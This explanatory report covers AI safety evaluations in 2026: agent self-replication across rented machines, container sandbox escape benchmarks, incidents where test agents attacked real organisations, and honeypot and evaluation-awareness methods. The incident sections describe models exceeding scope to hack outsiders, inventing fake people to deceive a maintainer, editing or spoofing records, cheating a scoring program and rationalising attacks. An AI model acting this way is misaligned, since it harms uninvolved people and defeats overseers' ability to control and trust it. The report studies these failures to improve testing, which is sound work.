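The test is more informative about self-replication by public models. In a separate experiment, the researchers rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and gave one instruction to a Qwen3.6-27B agent on the first. The agent broke into the second machine, installed a copy of itself and started it. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the third machine's copy did the same to the fourth. The whole process took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers then stopped it.

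Air and colleagues gave each machine a security flaw, suitable hardware and a pointer to the next target. They therefore did not test the search for vulnerable machines with the right hardware, which they think is probably the main obstacle to self-replication on the real internet.

### Letting a model break an inner wall

A test of whether a model can escape a sandbox has to include an environment it is allowed to escape. Evaluators therefore use *nested containment*, putting one closed environment inside another and letting the model attack only the inner one.

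Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), from the University of Oxford and AISI, describe SandboxEscapeBench in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*. They put each agent in a *container*, a walled-off area that shares the core of its operating system with the machine around it. That machine is a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The researchers deliberately weaken the container and leave a file containing a secret phrase outside it, in the virtual machine. An agent that submits the phrase has escaped from the container, but it is still inside the virtual machine and can't reach the computer that runs the test.

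The set has 18 tasks, each with a publicly known weakness. The easiest would take a security professional less than ten minutes, and the hardest would take one to two hours. Agents know they are in a container and have to escape, but they don't know its weakness. Nobody watches for intruders, and the agents don't have to be stealthy.

In the first round, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in about half their runs. They did well on the easier tasks, which mostly involve settings a careless administrator might really choose. Both succeeded 40% of the time at the middle level of difficulty, and no model solved any task at the top two levels.

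Within about two months, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, had solved every task at least once. The researchers set this 100% beside a figure of 56% for Opus 4.5, but the two numbers measure different things. The 56% is the share of individual runs that succeeded, while the 100% is the share of tasks on which at least one run did. With five runs per task, a model that succeeds half the time will solve a task at least once in 97% of cases:

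1 − 0.5^5 ≈ 0.97

Mythos Preview also had 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) to work with in each run, instead of 2.5 million. It failed 14 runs, which means it succeeded in about 84% if it had five runs at each of the 18 tasks, like the other models. This is still a large improvement on Opus 4.5, but part of it may come from the longer runs.

In all 14 failures, the sandbox stopped responding. The researchers found that agents caused such crashes by damaging the sandbox while attacking it. They count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and leave the agent unable to act. The test includes no defenders, and this scoring rule is one of the few ways it partly accounts for them.

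Nested containment is safe only if the model cannot break out of the outer layer. The evaluator therefore tests the inner layer, which is meant to fail, and has to trust the outer one, such as a virtual machine. They could test the virtual machine by putting it inside a third environment, but then they would have to trust that environment. However many layers they add, they cannot test the outermost one, which keeps the model off the internet.

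The inner container in SandboxEscapeBench also differs from the security around a leading model's weights. Marchand and colleagues note that the largest companies serving models typically use stronger isolation than an ordinary container, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises against relying on containers alone. An agent's container may not even be on the same machine as the model's weights. An agent that escaped could find little of interest in the file system and still have to break into a second, better-guarded network to reach the weights.

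An agent could also fail every SandboxEscapeBench task and still get out of a developer's network through a flaw nobody knew about, or by persuading an employee to help. The researchers excluded persuasion and attacks on the virtual machine, and used only known flaws so that the test would stay the same for every model. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* quotes them as saying that AISI keeps another set of tasks private for security and to protect the integrity of its evaluations.

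A score on these 18 tasks therefore shows whether a model can exploit known weaknesses in containers when told to. This matters to the many people who run agents in containers on their own computers, because the weaknesses in the easiest tasks resemble mistakes they might make.

Even a carefully built test can count a success that doesn't use the weakness it was designed to test. During development, models found four unintended ways to reach the secret phrase. Two of these used default login details that the researchers had left on the virtual machine. The agents reached the virtual machine without exploiting the container's intended weakness, but they did not get beyond the virtual machine. The researchers closed these routes and checked the records of successful runs for others.

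### Which way the missing pieces push the result

A test without defenders is too easy. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly" and thought the results would look much less frightening in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. He added that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network after every break-in would be very conspicuous.

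Air and colleagues are less confident that anyone would notice the copying in time. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. Large transfers are also routine on networks where people work with AI models.

Each view is plausible for a different kind of network. A developer has strong reason to watch for its own weights leaving, while the owner of a neglected server may not be watching. Leaving defenders out of the test therefore probably distorts the results for stages inside the developer's network more than for later stages.

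Weak identity checks also make a test too easy. A real bank or cloud company might ask for documents, a phone number or a video call, and might close the account a week later. These checks matter less if the model doesn't need an account. Palisade's agents got their computing power by breaking into a machine, which requires no identity check, so a model that can't rent a server isn't necessarily contained.

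Dummy tools can instead make a test underestimate what a model can do. A mock service supports only the actions its designer thought of, so a model that tries a workable but unexpected idea gets an error. Evaluators can avoid this by connecting the model to the real internet. AISI did so in a cybersecurity test in July 2026, and AISI's *Incident Report* describes how some agents then acted against real people and organisations.

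Limits on time and computing also make tests too hard. In SandboxEscapeBench's first round, success rose steadily as agents used more tokens, and many runs cost only about a dollar, so a determined attacker could easily afford to use more. Marchand and colleagues warn that a weakness isn't necessarily out of reach just because no model exploited it within a given budget. In Palisade's test, many of the Qwen agents that broke in but failed to produce a copy ran out of working memory or hit a limit on transfer time, which the researchers don't regard as failures of ability.

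Poor elicitation has a similar effect. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 27% of its SandboxEscapeBench runs, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. In 92% of its failed runs, it stopped before using up its budget. The researchers can't say why the newer model did worse, but a model that stops early may be more capable than its score suggests. They also gave their agents simple supporting software and no search tool. When they told Opus 4.5 which weakness to look for, its success rate on the hard tasks roughly doubled.

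Refusals can change a score as much as ability does. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of its 82 runs in Palisade's test. Its success rate was 33% with refusals excluded, and would be about 15% if they counted as failures. The higher rate is a better measure of what the model can do, since a determined user can often get past refusals, while the lower rate is closer to what would happen if a person just asked, though it also depends on how the researchers worded the request.

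These errors don't cancel out, and which ones matter depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude. If the test is meant to show that a model can't escape, missing defenders don't weaken the result, because a model that fails in an unguarded sandbox won't do better when someone is guarding it. Short time limits, clumsy tools and weak elicitation, however, could make that result falsely reassuring. Missing defenders and identity checks could mislead an evaluator who wants to show that a model can escape, because it might succeed only without them.

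A sandbox without defenders is best suited to reassuring people about weak models, provided that evaluators give the models plenty of time and good tools. Mythos Preview has solved every public SandboxEscapeBench task, and Opus 4.6 usually completed Palisade's, so those tests can't provide that reassurance for models at this level. To learn how such models would do against a real developer, evaluators will have to restore some of the difficulty that the sandbox leaves out. They could build a replica of the developer's network, fill it with dummy weights of realistic size, and have security staff defend it without knowing when the test will start. They would still need an outer sandbox that they were sure the model couldn't escape.

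## What happened when tests reached real people and systems?

In 2026, AI agents taking cybersecurity tests broke into real organisations' systems and tried to deceive real people, though their evaluators had meant them to attack only simulated targets. These safety failures also left records of capable models' behaviour towards real targets. Evaluators could not ethically have set out to collect such records.

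The agents reached the internet in different ways, and this affects what each incident is evidence of.

| Test | How the agents got online | What they reached | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber ranges | AISI gave them access on purpose | An open-source project, its maintainer and other people | AISI's security monitoring raised an alert |
| Anthropic's models in environments built by the testing company Irregular | A configuration error left a connection open | Four organisations | Anthropic reviewed records of past tests |
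| OpenAI's agents in an isolated test | They broke out | Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed a breach, and OpenAI later confirmed that its agents were responsible |

### A connection that AISI left open

In July 2026, AISI ran seven models in 122 runs to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for 35. The agents had to attack a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. AISI gave them internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions like a human attacker's. It also switched off the developers' *cyber classifiers*, filters that block dangerous requests, to measure the most the models could do. Both choices were common practice.

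Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took 19 actions on the live internet without AISI's authorisation. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 came from one Mythos 5 agent's long attempt at a *supply-chain attack*, which means tampering with software that other people install. The agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project, then invented several people to press the maintainer into approving it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

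The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no real-world harm, but it noted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. The people involved had no connection with the test. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent had mistaken two developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches it found in its research.

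AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and shut down every run within about an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring because nobody had built a system to watch the evaluation as it ran. By then, some of the activity was up to three days old.

Two faults in the test's design make the agents' behaviour harder to interpret. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to wrongly believe that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope. AISI also thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. These faults can't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

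AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outside systems alone or to avoid deceiving people. As OpenAI explains, the prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems that were not, but it included no rules for how the agents could use the internet. AISI hadn't thought such rules were clearly necessary, because the models' training was supposed to make them behave acceptably.

The software developer Simon Willison thought AISI should have expected attacks on real targets, which he called "entirely unsurprising" given open internet access and no classifiers. AISI partly agrees, saying it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. But the settings alone don't explain the attacks, because Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each completed 34 runs with the same open connection and took no unauthorised action. Switching off a classifier also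 only removes an outside filter; it doesn't give the model a reason to invent people and lie to a stranger.

### Environments that evaluators believed were closed

After OpenAI disclosed its own breach on 21 July, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude got into the real systems of three organisations. The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

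Three different models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs it had trouble reaching the simulated target and attacked the real company instead, getting into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
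- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model decided that all of this was part of the simulation.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then worked out that the company had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped.

The research model was the newest of the three, and Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with more advanced models responding better. It rightly warns against concluding much from this, since each model faced a different scenario with different clues, and two of the three appear in only one run each.

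Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026, that its first count had missed. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* describes how an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its own target, which made the task impossible. The model tried to quit eight times, but the test gave it no way to quit. It then looked for other ways to finish and attacked an outsider's machine. Evaluators could easily remove this pressure by letting an agent give up.

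All four attacks happened in evaluations that Irregular built. A configuration error at Irregular also connected OpenAI's agents to the internet, according to The Insider's *Исследователи уличили ИИ-агентов Anthropic и OpenAI в создании фальшивых личностей*. The cases therefore show how a fault at one supplier can undermine safety tests at more than one developer, not that several companies independently made the same mistake.

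The prompts were wrong about the internet, so these runs mostly show how models act when given a reason to think that nothing around them is real. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, which would be a failure to give the models the intended aims and restraint. By September, it had become more worried about the Mythos 5 case. It wrote that the misalignment in this case concerned it most, because the model had clear evidence that it was on the real internet and its actions were consistent with knowing this.

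### A breakout from an isolated test

OpenAI's agents broke out of containment by exploiting flaws in infrastructure that their environments shared. They gained internet access and reached other organisations' systems. OpenAI says the main cause was an unreleased research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and running with reduced safeguards. According to Anthropic, the agents used a previously unknown vulnerability. Evaluators can't check containment for a flaw nobody has discovered, so they can't prevent this kind of failure by reviewing configuration files alone.

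*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a days-long hack that AI agents coordinated on a message board nobody had approved. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents, each supposedly isolated in its own sandbox, exchanged more than 70,000 messages there, and about 700 took part in the attack. Two researchers from METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the incident.

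The agents were trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Greenblatt (2026) reports that within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to get their cheats accepted by the scoring program. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring program worked.

Less dramatic cheating seems to be common. In July, AISI reported that every model it had examined for cheating had attempted it, often without mentioning it in the reasoning it wrote as it worked. An agent that goes outside the test spoils the measurement even if it hurts nobody. If Mythos 5 had got its code approved and used it to reach the hidden data, a careless evaluator might have recorded a success at hacking the simulated network.

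The investigation also shows that evidence about such events can be unreliable. The investigators found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. Evaluators use these records to find out what an agent did, so an agent that can falsify them can hide a breach as well as a cheat. The investigators also had only six days to study an incident with 70,000 messages, and they depended on OpenAI for access. They say that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes otherwise.

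### Why the numbers are not rates

AISI's figures seem to be a rare measurement of how often models behave harmfully towards real targets. Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35, or 3%, and the other five models did so in none of their 44 runs.

However, the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used these. Some of the nine Mythos 5 runs may therefore have gone wrong only because an earlier one had, so the 21% could overstate how often an agent would go wrong without traces of earlier runs. The faulty instructions, which affected only some runs, could also have inflated the figure.

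The clean records of the other five models are also weak evidence. They averaged about nine runs each. By the formula for clean runs, nine of them can rule out only rates above about 28%, with 95% confidence:

1 − 0.05^(1/9) ≈ 0.28

A model as prone to this behaviour as Mythos 5 appeared to be could easily have come through nine runs without an incident.

Anthropic's figures are even harder to turn into a rate. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but Anthropic chose the 141,006 runs because Claude could have obtained internet access in them. Probably few of them had an open connection and a reason for Claude to use it. An evaluator would need to divide by the number of runs in which the model had a chance to attack a real target, and Anthropic's July account doesn't include that number.

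Evaluators may also not have found every case. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations by the end of July, and neither had noticed the intrusion on its own. AISI has scanned about 40,000 transcripts of its past evaluations, and METR (2026) reports that an initial scan of its own tests found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. By the autumn, the disclosures had grown to include Meta, Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Australia's prime minister had also confirmed that an OpenAI agent broke into the country's Medicare statistics portal.

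The incidents are much stronger evidence that the behaviour is possible, because it actually happened and nobody had to infer it from a proxy task. Safety-trained models deceived strangers and broke into companies without anyone telling them to target outsiders. Before July, a sceptic could reasonably have said that such behaviour appeared only in artificial demonstrations.

These incidents don't cover every danger that people associate with runaway agents, and they are little evidence of whether a model would try to steal its own weights. Anthropic says none of its models copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape, and AISI's agents didn't attack AISI's own systems. OpenAI's agents did escape, but the investigators traced this to an interest in a test score.

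### Whether the agents knew their targets were real

Better information might stop a model that attacks a real person because it mistakes them for part of a simulation, but it won't stop one that would attack anyway. In August, AISI said its evidence on this was mixed. The Mythos 5 agent had written that GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, was probably real, but it seems to have concluded that the developers there were part of the test.

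Mythos 5 reasoned similarly in Anthropic's incident. It first wrote that if the internet was real, publishing the package would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then concluded that the internet was fake, partly because the computers' clocks said 2026. When strangers' systems began to install the package, it mistook them for actors in the exercise.

Researchers tried to settle the matter by putting the model back into the same situation. The Indian Express's *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes how AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. AISI edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation. The model attacked as often as before, and it would agree that an attack would be harmful and then carry it out.

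Mythos 5 wrongly argued that real targets were simulated, but never the reverse. A model that was merely confused should sometimes make the opposite mistake too. AISI calls this pattern "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model favoured conclusions that would let it continue its task.

These results suggest that the belief in a simulation was at least partly an excuse, but they can't establish what the model believed in July. The replay was itself a test, and a model might discount the sentence saying that the target was real because a test designer could have made it up. The model's written reasoning may also not fully show what caused its actions.

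Anthropic also ran replays from a particular point in the July transcript. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of them, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The 83% is the chance of starting the attack once a run has reached that point, and most runs may never reach it. The comparison between models is more useful because they all started from the same place. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have had better training or been better at noticing the test.

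### Realism against containment

AISI had good reasons to allow internet access and switch off a filter in the test that led to the July incident. With no internet access and every filter on, the test could have understated what a model would do for a human attacker. But internet access also let the agent reach strangers, and the filter might have stopped it. Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what its own models did.

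Removing realism from a test protects outsiders, but it can hide the behaviour. If AISI had cut the connection in July, Mythos 5 would have solved the challenge or failed it, and AISI would probably have learned nothing about whether the model was willing to deceive people. The model would have been just as willing, and someone with less monitoring might have found out later.

That is a poor argument for leaving the connection open, because outsiders bear the harm. The maintainer never agreed to take part in an experiment on how people respond to an AI's deception, and no review board would have approved one on those terms. Developers could also face legal consequences. The lawyer Ilia Kolochenko told SC Media that prosecutors would have to investigate if a hacked organisation filed a criminal complaint.

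In August, AISI said it was adding to its cyber ranges the detailed network controls that its other evaluations already had. Staff must now justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. AISI was also introducing monitoring that can flag or block an action during a test, and checks that tasks are correctly specified and that an agent can solve them by the intended route. On 1 October, it published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. By then it was already publishing results from new tests.

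The changes affect what AISI can learn. Network controls remove the opportunity to misbehave, so evaluators can't see whether an agent would have taken it. Live monitoring preserves more evidence, because an evaluator can see an agent begin to contact a stranger and then stop it, provided the monitor reacts in time. Making every task solvable removes a source of confusion, but it may also make models look better behaved than they are, because people outside laboratories often give agents impossible tasks.

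Tests of hacking ability seem to lose fairly little when the internet is disconnected. In December 2026, AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI ran every test with the internet off. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

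AISI had again made a configuration error, which let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into. This time the error weakened a measurement but harmed nobody. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other limits of the test: no security staff responded to the attack, the network had no real users, and AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. It was also a test of capability, with no outsiders to attack, so it couldn't show whether either model would have left outsiders alone.

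### Simulating the outsiders

To study that question safely, AISI gave a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra a security test that included simulated internet targets, again with the cyber classifiers off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Like Mythos 5 in July, GPT-6 Astra created fake identities to deceive developers, and it used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

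AISI then fixed one fault in the July test with new instructions that limited the agent to a list of local systems. GPT-6 Astra still sometimes attacked simulated internet targets and completed the attack. Clear rules are therefore useful, but evaluators can't rely on them to contain a model.

GPT-6 Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which the other two models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor who said no might have prevented some of these attacks, so the 29.2% depends partly on the reply the evaluators chose.

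OpenAI's own tests seem to conflict with this. OpenAI says its alignment evaluations, taken together, show that GPT-6 Astra is less prone than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety rules. Both findings could be true, since a model can break fewer rules overall and still break one particular rule more often. Publishing only the overall result would make the model look safer than it is in the situation AISI tested.

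It is difficult to say how well the simulation reproduces the live event. Mythos 5 took nearly all the unauthorised actions in July, whereas the published percentages are for OpenAI's models. GPT-5.6 Sol is the only model with figures from both, and it attempted no supply-chain attack in its 35 live runs. If its true rate were 6.3%, the chance of seeing none in 35 independent runs would be about 10%:

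(1 − 0.063)^35 ≈ 0.10

The live record is therefore compatible with the simulated rate, but also with a much lower one.

The two tests also count different things. AISI's simulation figures count completed attacks, and whether an attack succeeds depends on how the simulated developers and their software respond. The 29.2% therefore can't be read as the chance of fooling a real maintainer like the one who looked at the code in July and refused it. A rate of completed attacks also mixes propensity with capability, so GPT-5.5's score of zero could mean that it tends not to attack outsiders or that it lacked the skill to finish.

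AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation, because GPT-6 Astra may have noticed signs that its surroundings were fake. This could bias the result in either direction, since a model might attack more freely if it thinks nobody will get hurt, or behave better if it thinks someone is watching. After reviewing the transcripts and the earlier incidents, AISI said only that it was "possible" the model would attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

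A simulation based on a past incident is best at finding repeats of that incident. AISI acknowledges that a full assessment would also have to catch new kinds of failure, and says that nobody yet knows how to do this. AISI could check how well the simulation serves its narrower purpose by running Mythos 5 in it with July's instructions and settings, then comparing the results with what the model did on the live internet. Evaluators almost never have a real outcome like this to test a proxy against.

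## Does a honeypot show what a model would do for real?

AISI was running a honeypot when it rebuilt its July incident with simulated strangers. In most honeypots, evaluators give the model a goal or a job and an opportunity to misbehave while pursuing it. They leave signs that nobody is watching, such as an absent supervisor. Without telling the model, they also make sure that nothing it does can affect anyone.

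A well-known example comes from Anthropic's 2025 experiments on *agentic misalignment*, in which an agent turns against the organisation it works for. A model that handles a company's email finds material it could use for blackmail. The version in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) gives the model an inbox of 11 emails and up to 22 turns to list, read and send messages. No real person receives any threat it sends.

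### A test for research sabotage

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes one set of honeypots in detail. They tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5.

The researchers began by giving each model the role of a research assistant inside a leading AI company, with tools copied from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They worked out what to copy by inspecting the requests that the real product sends. They ran the scenes on Petri, an open-source testing tool in which one language model simulates the people and computers that another model interacts with. Sonnet 4.5 played the colleagues and made up the result of every command.

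The job was to change, improve or monitor an AI model. For example, an assistant might have to write training examples that would make a model less likely to report wrongdoing without good reason. It could quietly do this badly, so that the other model stayed as it was or moved closer to the assistant's own values. The researchers varied the aim of the research, the kind of work, whether the assistant was helping to alter itself or a different model, and whether it worked alone or with a simulated colleague. They changed one of these at a time so they could see which affected the assistant's behaviour.

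Another language model then searched the transcripts for sabotage. People checked a sample of the runs it flagged, and all of the sampled runs were false alarms. Souly and colleagues therefore report no sabotage by any of the four models. However, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with research they objected to, such as work to reduce models' autonomy. An open refusal is much less worrying than sabotage, because the staff know about it.

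Souly and colleagues call this initial evidence that the early Opus 4.5 does not tend to sabotage research. They warn that a model might sabotage research only when it was very confident it would not be caught, or only after a trigger that never appeared in the test. When the models could reason before answering, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned in 36.3% of cases that it might be in a test, and the early Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%.

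Even these percentages depend on the counting method. Petri can rewind a conversation and try again after the model refuses or voices suspicion, so one scene may contain several attempts. If the model was suspicious in the first attempt but not in the last, the scene could be counted as suspicious or not suspicious.

### What newer models did

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later ran eight models through the simulation that AISI used on GPT-6 Astra. They ran each model through 100 scenes two to five times. Every scene sets a hacking challenge with a permitted target and opens with a summary of earlier failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave in its written reasoning when it didn't.

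| Model | Runs | Tried to attack an outsider | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
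| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5's score is less reassuring because the model mostly wrote that an attack would be too difficult. It might attack if the task were easier. Opus 4.8's 8% may also be too low, because the model ran out of room for its long reasoning in 153 of 200 runs.

The models Anthropic released after Mythos 5 did far better than it on the challenge, but they were also much more likely to suspect that it was a test of their alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

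### Finding out what a model suspects

AISI's worry about GPT-6 Astra applies to every honeypot. A model may behave better if it suspects its conduct is being tested, or worse if it suspects the situation is simulated, and it can suspect both at once.

The simplest way to measure how often a model suspects a test is to read its reasoning and count how often it mentions one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 describes a clear example, in which a prescription for ten times the normal dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, was about to go out with no pharmacist on duty. The model called this "a classic agentic safety test", considered what the "correct" behaviour for the test would be, and decided to raise the alarm but not to intervene itself.

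A model's silence about being tested is harder to interpret, since the model may recognise a test without writing that it has. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats stated suspicion as a lower bound on how often models recognise tests. It cites work by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of some runs. Models that don't write out their reasoning mentioned it in under 1%, though their behaviour didn't clearly suggest they were unaware.

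Evaluators can instead ask the model directly whether a transcript comes from an evaluation. Li and colleagues gave 12 models 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from ordinary use, and asked which were which. They scored the answers with AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89.

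A model that can't tell a test from real use when asked is unlikely to notice the difference unprompted, so Li and colleagues treat its accuracy when asked as an upper bound. The bound assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested. Asking can also make a model suspect a test. In a separate experiment, six models wrongly classed genuine coding sessions as evaluations in about half of their answers.

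Counting how often a model mentions a test during its runs and asking it afterwards can give very different results. In AISI's hacking scenes, the possibility of an alignment test came up in 2% of Mythos 5's runs, but when AISI asked the model afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified it as an alignment test.

Developers can also examine a model's internal activity with a *probe*. They record the activity on sentences about being tested and on similar sentences about other things, then measure how strongly the difference between the two shows up during a honeypot. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied. But a model may represent this difference internally without that affecting its behavior.

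Anthropic measured Mythos 5's awareness with probes, follow-up questions and a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words. All three methods showed high awareness across the behavioural tests, but their results agreed only weakly on which transcripts contained it. The company suggests the methods may capture different aspects of awareness, or some may be noisy or flawed.

### Is suspicion growing?

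Models' awareness of being tested seems to be increasing, though unevenly. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that stated awareness of evaluations rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run at OpenAI. Li and colleagues cite a rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures come from different tests, so their levels aren't comparable, but each shows a large increase within one model's training. In *EvalDetectBench*, the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google was also the best in its family at recognising tests.

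The results in Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, are less uniform. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced suspicion that it was being tested significantly more often than earlier models. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Opus 4.8 voiced such suspicion more than Opus 4.7 or Mythos Preview, though a second measure showed the opposite. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had significant awareness of being tested, but no sudden increase over its predecessors.

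Models' greater suspicion that they are being tested matters only if it changes what they do, and the evidence on this is mixed. In an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, described in *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert misbehaviour, while adding reasoning about being tested reduced it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic found Sonnet 4.5 more likely to misbehave in some honeypots when its awareness of being tested was reduced.

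The effect was smaller in Opus 4.6. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic as finding modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse, and limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic offered two explanations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than tests suggest. Or wondering whether it is being tested may be part of how it spots misuse, in which case it would also wonder this when dealing with a real criminal.

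*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models' statements about being tested barely affected their behaviour. Telling a model that a scene is real also seems to make little difference. In the blackmail scene, a specially trained version of the small public model Qwen3.6-27B blackmailed someone in 13 of 120 runs. When the researchers added a statement that this was a live corporate mailbox, the count was between 8 and 20 out of 120, depending on where they put the statement. Either suspicion of being tested had little influence on this model, or the model didn't believe the statement.

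### How far the real rate could be from the observed one

A honeypot's result averages two kinds of run, those the model takes as real and those it takes as staged:

observed rate = (share taken as real × misconduct rate in those runs) + (share taken as staged × misconduct rate in those runs)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs and takes 10% of them as real. If it behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, all the misconduct falls in that 10%:

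1% = (10% × 10%) + (90% × 0%)

It would then misbehave in 10% of the runs it took as real, ten times the observed rate. The rate would be 1% if suspicion made no difference, and zero if the model misbehaved only when it thought nothing was at stake. The test result is compatible with all three rates.

The same reasoning applies to AISI's hacking scenes. Järviniemi and colleagues counted how often each model stated that the results of its commands were fabricated. If those statements were a perfect guide to what the models believed, the attack rate in the remaining runs would have to lie within these limits:

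| Model | Observed attack rate | Runs in which it called results fabricated | Possible attack rate in the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% | About 56% to 67% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% | 0% to about 9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% | 0% to 100% |

On this measure, suspicion could hardly have affected Mythos 5's result. GPT-6 Astra called the results fabricated in nearly nine runs out of ten, so despite its 32% result, its rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100% if it believed its surroundings were real.

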